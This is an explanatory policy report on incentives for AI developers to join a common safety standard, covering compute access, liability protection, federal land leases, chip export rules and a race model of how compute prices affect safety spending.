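# Incentives for AI Developers to Join a Common Safety Standard: Compute Access, Liability Protection and Certification

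## What makes a safety standard worth joining

A common safety standard is a set of safety and security practices that several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) follow, by agreement or because a law requires it. Typical practices are testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft and misuse, and letting an outside auditor check the work. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

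Following a safety standard takes money and time, and AI developers can decline to join one unless the law requires it. Governments and private bodies have therefore offered or proposed rewards for joining. These include easier access to compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models), protection from lawsuits or regulatory burden, and certificates that customers and insurers value. Such a reward gives developers a reason to join if only members receive it.

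### Why developers may spend too little on safety

A company that sells an unsafe product pays for part of the harm through lost customers, fines and court judgments. Economists call the harm that falls on people outside the sale a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault. A driver might pay extra for better brakes, but the pedestrian in front of the car has no say in the purchase. Many people harmed by AI also have no say in its purchase. For example, when a court system buys software that scores defendants before trial, a biased score harms the defendant. Companies have even less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

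Lawsuits close some of this gap, but their effect is limited because a court cannot collect more money than a company has (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). The threat of damages therefore gives a company no more reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it several times over than one that would only just bankrupt it.

Competition can also increase safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run customer chatbots. The agencies bear the cost when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, and a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs relative to its rivals', so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The provider may still spend too little, because its access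 fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. The model covers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce and excludes catastrophes, so the result is reassuring mainly about failures that paying customers notice.

Time matters as well as money. The first company to release a new kind of system can lock in customers and secure scarce chips and staff before its rivals do. If one company cuts back on testing to move faster, the others fall behind and have a reason to do the same. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better than pioneers, which makes speed less valuable and reduces the pressure to cut testing. They also ask why drug companies, which care about speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and buyers already penalize drug companies for their failures.

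In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game is only limited evidence of how company executives behave, but people in the industry describe similar pressure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports on executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own.

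Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on both pressures. In the model, three labs pass through a period that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prospects of all three. Consider one lab that is deciding whether to arrive a month later:

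- The month costs it 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff. Of this, 0.25 is the ordinary cost of waiting for income and 2.5 is the improvement in its rivals' chances of winning the commercial prize.
- One lab's delay removes only a third of the danger that the same delay by all three would remove. The lab therefore accepts the month only if a delay by all three would cut cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, summed over the period) by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 0.083.
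- Under a rule that slows all three together, nobody loses ground on the prize and all of the danger counts. A cut of 0.0025 is then enough.

In Gan's model, racing labs finish in 18 months, and labs under the common rule take 69. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into research, so the model partly assumes that the prize dominates. The calibration also assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 per cent, the racing lab's threshold is about seven times the common rule's, compared with 33 times in the baseline. The racing lab's threshold is still higher, and one lab acting alone still achieves less than a common rule would. If one lab adopts the slow pace by itself, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the risk reduction that the common rule would bring.

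### A pledge, a rewarded standard and a legal duty

A pledge is a public promise that earns a company no specific reward and carries no set penalty for breaking it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. According to the accord's text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

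A voluntary standard with a reward also lets each company decide whether to join, but members receive a benefit, such as compute access, liability protection or certification. A company that leaves or fails its audit loses that benefit.

Some safety requirements are legal duties, so developers cannot choose whether to follow them. California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026, and it also requires them to report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Tam's *United States* lists yearly independent audits in Illinois from 2028. A company may join a voluntary scheme partly because it expects a compulsory one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for federal bills that would impose safety frameworks on frontier developers.

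### The participation condition

A company that cares only about profit joins a voluntary standard when

compute benefit + liability saving + friction saving + extra sales from the label ≥ compliance cost + cost of delay.

Each term on the left is what the company would have as a member minus what it would have outside. The liability saving is the expected fall in damages, settlements and legal fees. The friction saving is the time, paperwork and legal uncertainty the company avoids when dealing with regulators. On the right, compliance cost covers testing, security, staff and auditors. Much of this cost is the same for a small firm as for a large one. The cost of delay is the income and market position the company loses while a finished model awaits release.

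Suppose a developer would spend $20m on compliance and lose another $80m because the standard's tests would delay its next model by a month. Lower liability, less friction and extra sales from the label would together bring in $30m. Joining would leave the company $70m worse off, so it stays out. If the government then offered members electricity for a new data centre six months earlier than they could otherwise get it, and the company valued those months at $200m, joining would leave it $130m better off.

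| Invented offer | Benefits of joining | Costs of joining | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compute benefit | $30m | $100m | −$70m |
| Power six months early, members only | $230m | $100m | +$130m |
| Power six months early, everyone | $30m | $100m | −$70m |

The government offered more than it needed to in this example. A compute benefit of $70m would have been enough, and if each of the six months is worth the same, getting power a little over two months early would have provided it. A faster test would also have worked, because a delay of three or four days would reduce the cost of waiting to about $10m, and the original $30m would then cover everything.

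A month is a realistic delay. After a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government review of new models, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to consider allowing for an access period of up to 30 days in their release plans. Fortune (2026) observed that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome in such a competitive industry.

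The $80m also depends on what rivals do. In Gan's model, a delay reduces a lab's payoff by 2.75 per cent if the lab bears it alone, but by only 0.25 per cent if all the labs share it. As an illustration, if the same eleven-to-one ratio held in the example, a shared month of delay would cost the company about $7m. Its total costs would then be $27m, and it would join for $30m without any offer of power. A standard can therefore fail because each company expects the others to stay out, even though all of them would join if they expected the others to join.

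Askell and colleagues give the general form. Let *p* be the probability that a rival cooperates, which here means joining the standard. The company receives *a* if both join, *b* if it joins alone, *c* if only the rival joins and *d* if neither does. Joining pays when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose a company receives a reward *R* for joining, whatever its rival does. Both *a* and *b* rise by *R*, so the left side rises by *R* whatever the value of *p*. A large enough reward therefore brings in even a company that does not trust its rivals at all. A smaller reward is enough for a company that already trusts its rivals, provided the gain from staying out shrinks as more rivals join.

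### Benefits that outsiders cannot get

In the table's last row, the company receives the same power on the same date but stays out of the standard. It receives the $200m whether or not it joins, so the $200m does not affect its decision. Economists call a benefit excludable if the provider can withhold it from anyone who has not met the conditions, and only the excludable part of a benefit belongs in the participation condition.

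A lease on government land and a place in the queue for a grid connection are excludable benefits, meaning they can be reserved for developers that join the standard. A tax cut for data centres that every developer qualifies for, or a safety test that a government laboratory publishes for anyone to use, may be good policy, but it doesn't increase members' advantage over outsiders. A safety label is excludable only while somebody stops outsiders from using it or a close imitation.

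Legal protection is a harder case, because some of it reaches outsiders by default.

### Four grades of legal protection

Tort law is the part of civil law under which injured people sue for compensation. The most common tort claim is negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so harmed someone it had a duty not to injure carelessly. Reasonable care is the level of precaution the law demands in the circumstances. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that AI developers in the United States already owe this duty of care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk.

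Courts consider industry practice when deciding how much care the law requires, but they are not bound by it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, yet the court held that the tug's owner had breached the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost for want of one. A developer that follows common practice can therefore still be found liable, and the same reasoning applies to one that follows a formal standard.

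How much a standard protects its members depends on the legal effect the legislature gives it. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a developer whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Suppose the machines' owners sue, and the developer had followed the common standard.

*Immunity* is the strongest protection. Once a developer shows it met the conditions, the court dismisses the claim without considering whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

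With an *affirmative defence*, the suit goes ahead and the developer must plead and prove that it complied with the standard. If it does, it wins even if the plaintiffs can show that it was careless. A developer with incomplete records may be unable to prove compliance and so lose the protection.

Under a *rebuttable presumption*, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the owners prove otherwise, for example with messages in which engineers warned that the test environment leaked.

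*Compliance as evidence only* is the weakest grade of liability protection and the usual American rule. The jury hears that the developer followed the standard, weighs this with the other evidence, and may still find negligence.

The boundaries are less clear in practice, since a statute can use the word "immunity" for something that the company must plead and prove like any other defence. Legislators also disagree about whether to grant protection at all, and California's SB 813, a bill on independent AI auditors, lost its liability shield as it moved through the legislature. A presumption of reasonable care also doesn't protect against strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it took every precaution. American courts have yet to settle how far strict liability applies to AI developers.

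Being able to cite compliance as evidence in court gives developers little reason to join a standard, because a developer that runs the same tests without joining can also tell the jury about them. Non-members that ignore the standard's practices face more pressure, since courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue on similar grounds that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. A widely adopted standard may therefore increase the legal risk of ignoring its practices, though not necessarily the risk of declining membership.

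Stronger liability protection is easier to reserve for members and worth more to them, but victims lose the damages that developers no longer owe. It therefore enlarges the externality unless the standard prevents enough harm to make up for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that immunity in return for compliance weakens a company's reasons to do more than the standard requires, and could keep safety practice from improving while the field is still young.

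The level of liability protection also affects which developers join. An overconfident developer expects few lawsuits and sees little value in protection, while one that knows its models are dangerous values it highly. Voluntary schemes tend to attract the firms with the most to hide, because those firms gain the most from the label. This problem, called adverse selection, is most likely where nobody checks members closely, since a careless firm can then get the reward without becoming careful.

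## Land, power and chips offered in return for security

Computing power bears more directly on the race between developers than any other reward for joining a safety standard. Askell and colleagues suggested in 2019 that early access to the latest generation of computing power could encourage good conduct. They mentioned the idea in a single line of a list that also covered public praise and criticism, economic rewards and legal penalties. They did not say who would provide the computing power or what a company would have to do to get it.

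Early access to compute could partly make up for delaying a release. A developer that holds a model back for a month of tests falls less far behind its competitors if it can start training the next one sooner, though it may not spend any more on safety as a result.

Governments can offer land, power and chips in return for security because they own land, issue permits and license chip exports. The United States made two such offers in January 2025, and a think tank proposed a third soon afterwards. The main condition in all three was security, which here means protecting chips and model weights from theft and sabotage. Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

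### Leases on federal land

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, in his last week in office. An executive order binds federal agencies, but a later president can revoke it. The Departments of Defense and Energy each had to look for at least three sites on their own land and lease them by competition to companies that would build frontier AI data centres. A frontier AI data centre can train a model roughly as good as the best of its day. The target was to start construction by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

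Lessees had to pay fair market value for the land, along with the cost of environmental reviews, new transmission lines and eventual dismantling. The order offered them faster permits and grid connections. Agencies aimed to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025, and the Energy Department had to list underused connection points on the grid and work with grid companies to connect the sites by the end of 2027.

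In return, the two departments had to write a set of conditions into the leases, as far as their legal powers and the national interest allowed. Four of them matter most here:

- Lessees had to follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. The standards covered everything used or stored at the site, including model weights.
- Anyone who owned or operated a data centre on the site had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The memorandum would "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models, to assess risks to national security and other significant risks.
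- Lessees had to buy enough new clean power to match the data centre's electricity use hour by hour.
- They had to draw up plans to offer computing power that frontier training did not need to startups and small firms, on non-discriminatory terms.

The leases would also have required companies to disclose their investors and to give the government access to their models for national security work.

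The evaluation condition was broad but mild. It covered models that a company developed, ran or stored at the site, so it applied to a developer that trained a model elsewhere but served customers from federal land. But it required companies only to agree to cooperate on evaluations. It set no pass mark and did not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly. The security condition was tougher, because the Defense Department had a year to issue regulations, with penalties, on protecting the computing hardware at its sites, and the Energy Department had to impose much the same rules at its own sites.

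The evaluation condition also applied to the data centre's owner or operator, who need not be the developer. The order allowed one company to own a site, another to operate it and a third to work there. A property company could therefore have signed the memorandum and rented the site to the developer whose models needed testing. The condition would have bound that developer only if the property company had included it in their contract.

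President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) that the order would have saddled data centres on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). This objection concerned the labour, community and energy conditions, but revoking the order also removed its security and evaluation conditions.

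The replacement, Executive Order 14318, still offers federal sites but sets no conditions on testing models or securing their weights (*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, Federal Register, 2025). Biden's order offered help with permits to projects on federal sites, whose lessees had accepted the conditions. Under Trump's order, a data centre on federal or private land qualifies for faster permits if its sponsor commits at least $500m or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Every frontier developer builds at that scale. Faster permits are therefore no longer an excludable benefit, since a developer gets them whether or not it follows any safety standard.

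### What later bidders had to offer

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites for AI data centers, all with a nuclear past: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, bidders compete on technological readiness, financial viability and detailed plans for getting through regulation and permitting.

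The Oak Ridge documents use "security" in a narrower sense than Biden's order. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) makes construction subject to the department's security requirements and forbids activities that would harm the site's security. It also prohibits "entities of concern" and includes provisions on foreign connections. These clauses protect a government site and keep out unwelcome owners. The department could still negotiate terms for protecting weights or evaluating models in an individual lease, but the president's order no longer requires it to.

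The government did ask for other things. In Idaho it wanted rent, mostly in cash, and *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that it would look favourably on projects that came with new nuclear power. At Oak Ridge, one aim was computing infrastructure that the neighbouring national laboratory could use from October 2028. The Air Force offered more than 3,000 acres on five bases, a plan that raised worries about security and land use, according to Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025). Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* lists the terms as cash or payment in kind and, where a developer builds its own power source, first refusal for the base on that power during a grid outage. So federal agencies do attach conditions to leases, but since July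 2025 they have mostly wanted money, energy and help with their own missions.

The programme has moved slowly. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land* (2026), a notice for Oak Ridge posted in January 2026, announced that the department had temporarily paused all its AI and energy land solicitations for a review. Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge — for now* reports that by September the department had stopped accepting proposals for Oak Ridge and turned to sites in Kentucky and Ohio.

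Two projects advanced in July 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites* (2026). At Paducah, the Department of Energy announced a partnership with the investor Brookfield, the energy company NextEra and three local power suppliers. At Savannah River, it chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, for lease negotiations. None of these companies trains frontier models, so any safety condition the government set at either site would have to bind whichever developer eventually rents the computers.

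### Special Compute Zones

In early 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a more ambitious version of the bargain, based on an argument about why developers protect their models too weakly.

Training a frontier model costs an enormous amount, but a thief who copies the weights can run it for a modest sum. Developers have too little reason to prevent theft because they bear only the commercial loss, while the public bears the other harms, including the danger that a hostile state will use the model against it. Competition weakens the incentive further, since a company that paid for defences strong enough to stop China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind rivals that had not. Even with enough money, private companies generally lack the expertise to keep out such attackers and need help from American intelligence agencies.

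The government therefore has to make strong security worthwhile for companies, and IFP thinks the most valuable thing it can offer is easier and faster access to energy. IFP proposes "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each. That is the output of several nuclear power plants, and about 50 times the size of the biggest cluster in early 2025. Likely sites include federal land, areas with existing nuclear capacity, coal plants that are about to close, and regions with good geothermal prospects. The zones might eventually total tens or even hundreds of gigawatts.

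The government would speed up permits and help finance new kinds of power plant. It would also use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president steer industry for national defence, to clear shortages of equipment such as gas turbines. In return, the companies would commit to investing in security and working with the government to protect the technology.

IFP had three complaints about Biden's order. It contained no full plan for faster permits, it insisted on clean power when gas would have to supply much of the near-term need, and its security requirements were too weak to stop a determined state. IFP wanted the government to offer developers more help, on the condition that they improve their security. Trump's order of July 2025 provides much of that help. It speeds up environmental reviews, calls for loans, grants and tax incentives, and counts gas turbines among the equipment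 that qualifies, but it does not call for stronger security in return.

The market-failure argument is persuasive about theft, where the public plainly stands to lose more than the company, but less convincing about whether energy can make up the difference. The exchange changes a company's behaviour only if the power is worth more to it than the security costs, and IFP's standard, which requires security good enough to resist a leading intelligence service, would be expensive to meet. Every leading developer would also have to want the power. If one already had electricity and stayed out, the others would again be paying for security that a rival did without.

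The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues instead that data centres on federal land should be publicly owned. The government could then set terms directly for each developer that used the computers and cut off any that broke them, rather than bargain with a private owner and hope that the conditions reached the developer. Unlike several private owners of compute, a public owner would also have no commercial AI model of its own to favour.

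A large data centre would be expensive for the government to fund itself. IFP estimates the capital cost at about $45,000 per processor, for the generation before last year's. If each processor and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, a 5-gigawatt cluster holds about 3.6 million of them and costs roughly $160bn. A lease gives the government influence over such a site without paying for it, but less than it would have if it paid, and how much depends on how strongly the company wants the site.

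### Chips for approved data-centre operators

The third offer concerned chips for data centres abroad. American export law lets the Commerce Department designate a buyer as a "validated end user", so sellers can ship to it without a separate licence each time. The department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, created a universal version of this status in the same week as Biden's order on federal land.

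The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries were in the third group, with a default limit of about 50,000 advanced processors each through 2027.

Only companies that were headquartered in the first group, and whose ultimate parent was too, could apply for universal status. A company that obtained it could install chips in data centres in the middle group without applying for a licence each time or using up a country's limit. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. For the largest cloud companies, 7 per cent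 could have meant hundreds of thousands of chips.

The status again came with security requirements. Holders had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline that the American government sets for ordinary cloud services, along with rules on physical security, staff and reporting. One strength of this incentive was that the status had clear entry conditions, and a company without it could not get the same access by behaving well on its own. But the incentive reached only companies that wanted to build in the middle group of countries. A developer that trained and served its models from American data centres did not need the status. The conditions also covered only the protection of chips and data, not whether a model was safe to release.

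The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with the dozens of countries in the middle group. That left exports under the older controls, which the government introduced in 2022 and extended to 43 more countries in 2023. The department decides on each licence individually under these controls, and governments can negotiate over the licences.

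The exchange of chips for security continued after the rule ended. In November 2025 the department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors each, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. A negotiated licence can require as much security as a published rule, but it is a weaker incentive for other companies because they cannot tell from it what they would have to do to get the same access.

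Some scholars have proposed the same exchange between states. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits with other countries, and coordinate to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. Their control of the chip supply chain gives them the means to do this. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) propose an international body to certify whether each jurisdiction's regulators enforce a minimum standard. Certified countries could refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified ones or to import goods made with AI from them. Even a careful developer in an uncertified country would then lose access to those chips and markets, which would give it a reason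 to press its government for better enforcement.

### How much early power is worth

These bargains work only if developers cannot easily get power and permits elsewhere. IFP's figures from early 2025 suggest power was very scarce then. A new transmission line took ten years on average, and annual US construction had fallen from 4,000 miles of line in 2013 to about 500. GE Vernova, the world's largest maker of gas turbines, was reportedly sold out beyond 2030. If so, anyone who wanted a new turbine in late 2026 still faced a long wait.

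Cheaper electricity would be a weak reward even so. IFP spreads the $45,000 capital cost over four years, which comes to $11,250 a year for each processor, and puts electricity at about 5 per cent of that, or some $560. For a data centre with 100,000 processors:

| Change | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Electricity at half price for a year | about $28m |
| Power six months earlier, if the processors would otherwise stand idle | about $560m |

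The second figure is an upper estimate of the wasted capital, because a company that sees the delay coming can buy its processors later or install them elsewhere. But it excludes what the company would have earned by training a model half a year sooner. Either way, developers care far more about when the power arrives than about what it costs.

The federal leases do little to bring that date forward. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* explains that in Idaho the Energy Department offers land but no access to its own electricity network, no water rights and no fibre connection. At Oak Ridge the tenant must find its own grid connection, and the project must be viable without government support beyond a possible loan. In World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*, Darío Gil, the department's Under Secretary for Science,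 describes the Oak Ridge offer as a chance for companies to anchor a partnership with the national laboratories, which may appeal to some bidders but won't get a data centre connected any sooner.

Easier permitting could be the main advantage of a federal site, but law firms disagree on how much easier it will be. Hogan Lovells reports that the department promised to make liberal use of categorical exclusions, which spare a project a detailed environmental review. Perkins Coie saw no sign of substantial exemptions in the solicitations and warned that the ambitious construction schedules might slip. The firm also named grid connection and access to transmission as the largest remaining vulnerabilities for big new power plants. The government therefore offers land more readily than the rest of the package, but developers are not short of land.

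If a lease saves a developer little time, the government can't ask for much in return, because a developer facing an expensive security condition could build somewhere else. The connection work in Biden's order and the power financing in IFP's plan were worth more to developers, so the government could have attached stricter conditions to them.

### Developers that can build without help

The richest developers have alternatives to these offers. Microsoft signed a contract to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and OpenAI and SoftBank announced plans in early 2025 to spend $500bn on AI infrastructure within four years. A company can also generate power on its own site to avoid waiting for the grid. Builders converting an old tile factory in Oregon into a data centre did this after learning that the project would need a long study by the local power company. The Gulf states offer cheap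 fuel and money from large sovereign wealth funds to anyone willing to build there.

Each of these alternatives has drawbacks. On-site gas needs turbines, new reactors take years, and a data centre in the Gulf depends on American export licences and faces a greater risk of theft. The value of the government's offer therefore depends on how much faster it is than the developer's best alternative.

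A small change in that alternative can reverse the developer's decision. In the invented example from the previous section, joining the standard cost a developer $100m and brought it power six months early, worth $200m, plus $30m in other benefits. If the developer could get on-site gas running four months early without joining, the government's offer would save it only two months, worth about $67m. The benefits of joining would then total about $97m, less than the $100m cost, so the developer would not join.

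A developer with less money has fewer alternatives and would gain more from the same offer. A standard that rewards members with electricity may therefore recruit smaller developers first, while the leaders, whose models pose the greatest risks, can most easily do without the reward. But as long as money can't shorten the queues for gas turbines and grid connections, a government that controlled places in those queues would have something to offer even the richest company.

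### Secure models can still be unsafe

Security is best understood as one part of a common safety standard. Security rules prevent one important kind of harm, in which a thief steals a model and strips out its safeguards, after which it matters little how well the developer tested them. But a developer that guards its weights perfectly can still release a model that helps a customer build a weapon or behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and security rules do not address either problem.

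Governments ask for security first for practical reasons. Standards for securing computer systems already exist, inspectors know how to check them, and a government that fears foreign espionage wants the result for its own sake. Tests for dangerous abilities are newer, and experts still disagree about what counts as a pass. Security requirements are also easier to tie to a site than testing requirements are. A landlord can inspect the fences, locks and networks of a data centre, but a developer can train a model at one site, modify it at a second and serve customers from a third. Biden's order therefore covered any model that used the site, but a developer that wanted to avoid evaluation could still have kept its most worrying model off federal land.

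Offering compute access could improve safety as well as security if the conditions applied to the developer and all its frontier models, wherever it ran them. That would be asking much more in return for a single lease, and few developers would agree without a larger reward.

### Rewards that outlast a government

Biden's order on federal land lasted 190 days. The Diffusion Rule lasted about four months and was withdrawn before companies had to comply with it. Both came in the last week of his administration, and both ended before any company had built plans around them and so had a reason to defend them. The Energy Department issued the first of its four site solicitations in September 2025, after Biden's order was revoked. The pause a few months later shows that an offer can also stall without a change of government.

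Developers will probably allow for this. Suppose that the developer in the example has no other source of power and has to pay for compliance and delay now, in the hope of power later. It needs $70m of value from the power to break even, and the power is worth $200m if it comes, so it will join only if it thinks the government is at least 35 per cent likely to keep its promise. If on-site gas reduces the value of the offer to $67m, as before, the developer will not join even if it is certain that the government will keep its promise.

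A signed lease is safer than an order because a company can go to court if the government breaks its contract. The Energy Department expects data centres in Idaho to operate under leases of ten years or more, long enough to span several presidential terms. But a lease protects the developer's land and power better than it protects the security and testing conditions, because only the government has a reason to insist on those. A later government that cares less about security and testing can agree to drop both, and the developer would not object. Congress could prevent that by writing the conditions into a statute, so that no department could waive them alone.

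## A model of cheaper compute and safety spending

The federal offers of 2025 made compute conditional on security. A government could instead make compute cheaper without conditions, hoping that developers would spend some of the savings on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model of an AI race to work out when that would help. It finds that cheaper compute can make a disaster less or more likely, depending on how much harder AI systems become to make safe as they improve and on which developers get the discount.

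### How the model works

Two or more developers compete for one prize. Each buys compute at a price *r* per unit and splits it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster. All of them decide at the same time. If a developer puts *P* units into performance and *S* units into safety, it gets

performance: *p* = *B* × *P*ᵝ

safety: *s* = *A* × *S*ᵅ ÷ *p*ᶿ

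The other symbols describe the technology:

- *B* and *A* measure how productive the developer is at performance work and at safety work.
- β and α measure how quickly results grow with compute. At 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the result.
- θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. At θ = 1, a system that performs twice as well is twice as hard to make safe. At θ = 0, performance makes no difference. A negative θ means that better systems are easier to make safe.

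A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers. Its safety level, *s*, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 per cent chance that it does not cause one. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and the chance that none does, σ, is the product of each developer's chance of not causing one. In a second version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

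The prize is worth 1. A disaster cancels it and costs each developer a further *d*. In the main version, a developer's expected payoff is therefore

σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*S* + *P*).

The first term is the prize, weighted by the chance of winning it safely. The second is the expected cost of a disaster, and the third is the compute bill. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer could do better by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. The equations are generally too complicated to solve by hand, so a computer adjusts each developer's choice in turn until none wants to change. Jensen and colleagues checked their four main claims this way at many parameter values, and they call them robust observations rather than mathematical proofs.

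### When dearer compute makes a disaster less likely

The first claim is that when identical developers all pay the same price, raising that price makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is smaller.

Suppose a developer buys twice as much compute for both safety and performance, doubling *S* and *P*. The extra safety compute multiplies *s* by 2ᵅ, but the better performance divides it by 2 to the power θβ. When θβ is larger than α, *s* falls, so bigger projects are more dangerous and expensive compute helps by keeping them small. When α is larger, *s* rises and cheap compute helps.

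Solving the equations for two identical developers with invented values shows how large both effects are. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, each developer would lose half the value of the prize in a disaster, and each starts with a 10 per cent chance of causing one. The overall chance of a disaster is 19 per cent. Now suppose the price of compute halves for both.

| After the price halves | Mild trade-off (θ = 0.5) | Steep trade-off (θ = 2) |
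|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety | up 84% | up 109% |
| Compute for performance | up 110% | up 53% |
| Each developer's odds of causing no disaster | from 9 to 10.1 | from 9 to 8.5 |
| Chance of a disaster | from 19% to 17.2% | from 19% to 20.0% |

(*B* is 1 and the price falls from 1 to 0.5. *A* is 23.9 in the first column and 0.906 in the second, so that both start from the same odds.)

In the steep case, a disaster becomes more likely even though the developers more than double their safety compute. The extra compute increases what safety work achieves by 44 per cent, but performance also rises by 24 per cent, which at θ = 2 makes the system 53 per cent harder to make safe. A government that judged its subsidy by safety spending would wrongly conclude that the subsidy had reduced the risk.

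Shenzhen's city government offers discounts of this size, covering up to half of firms' compute costs under a programme worth 500 million yuan a year, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). That paper measures the value of such subsidies as consumers' gains minus the public cost, without counting the effect on the chance of a disaster.

### Discounts for one developer

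A government or a cloud company can also charge developers different prices. Jensen and colleagues point out that cloud companies already do this, and give Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example.

Their second claim is that a large enough discount for one developer can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as the government likes, provided a disaster harms developers beyond the loss of the prize. With nearly free compute, the favoured developer is so far ahead that it can spend heavily on safety instead of putting everything into performance. Its rival has almost no chance of the prize, so its main reason to spend anything is to avoid the harm from a disaster, and it spends on safety.

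But as one developer's price falls below its rival's, safety at first gets worse unless θ is low, and improves only once the discount is large enough to end the contest. The claim also holds only if the prize is fixed in size. A developer that valued a better system for its own sake, or wanted it sooner, would keep pushing performance even without a close rival.

The third claim compares a discount for the developer that is better at performance work (higher *B*) with the same discount for its weaker rival. When θ is high, both are reluctant to spend much on safety, and the discount does more good if it goes to the stronger developer. It widens that developer's lead and eases some of the competitive pressure on it, so it spends more on safety. The weaker one would still be behind with the discount, and would still underspend on safety. When θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety,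 and the discount does more good if it goes to the weaker developer, because a wider gap mainly pushes that developer to underspend on safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which covers every case in which performance makes safety harder.

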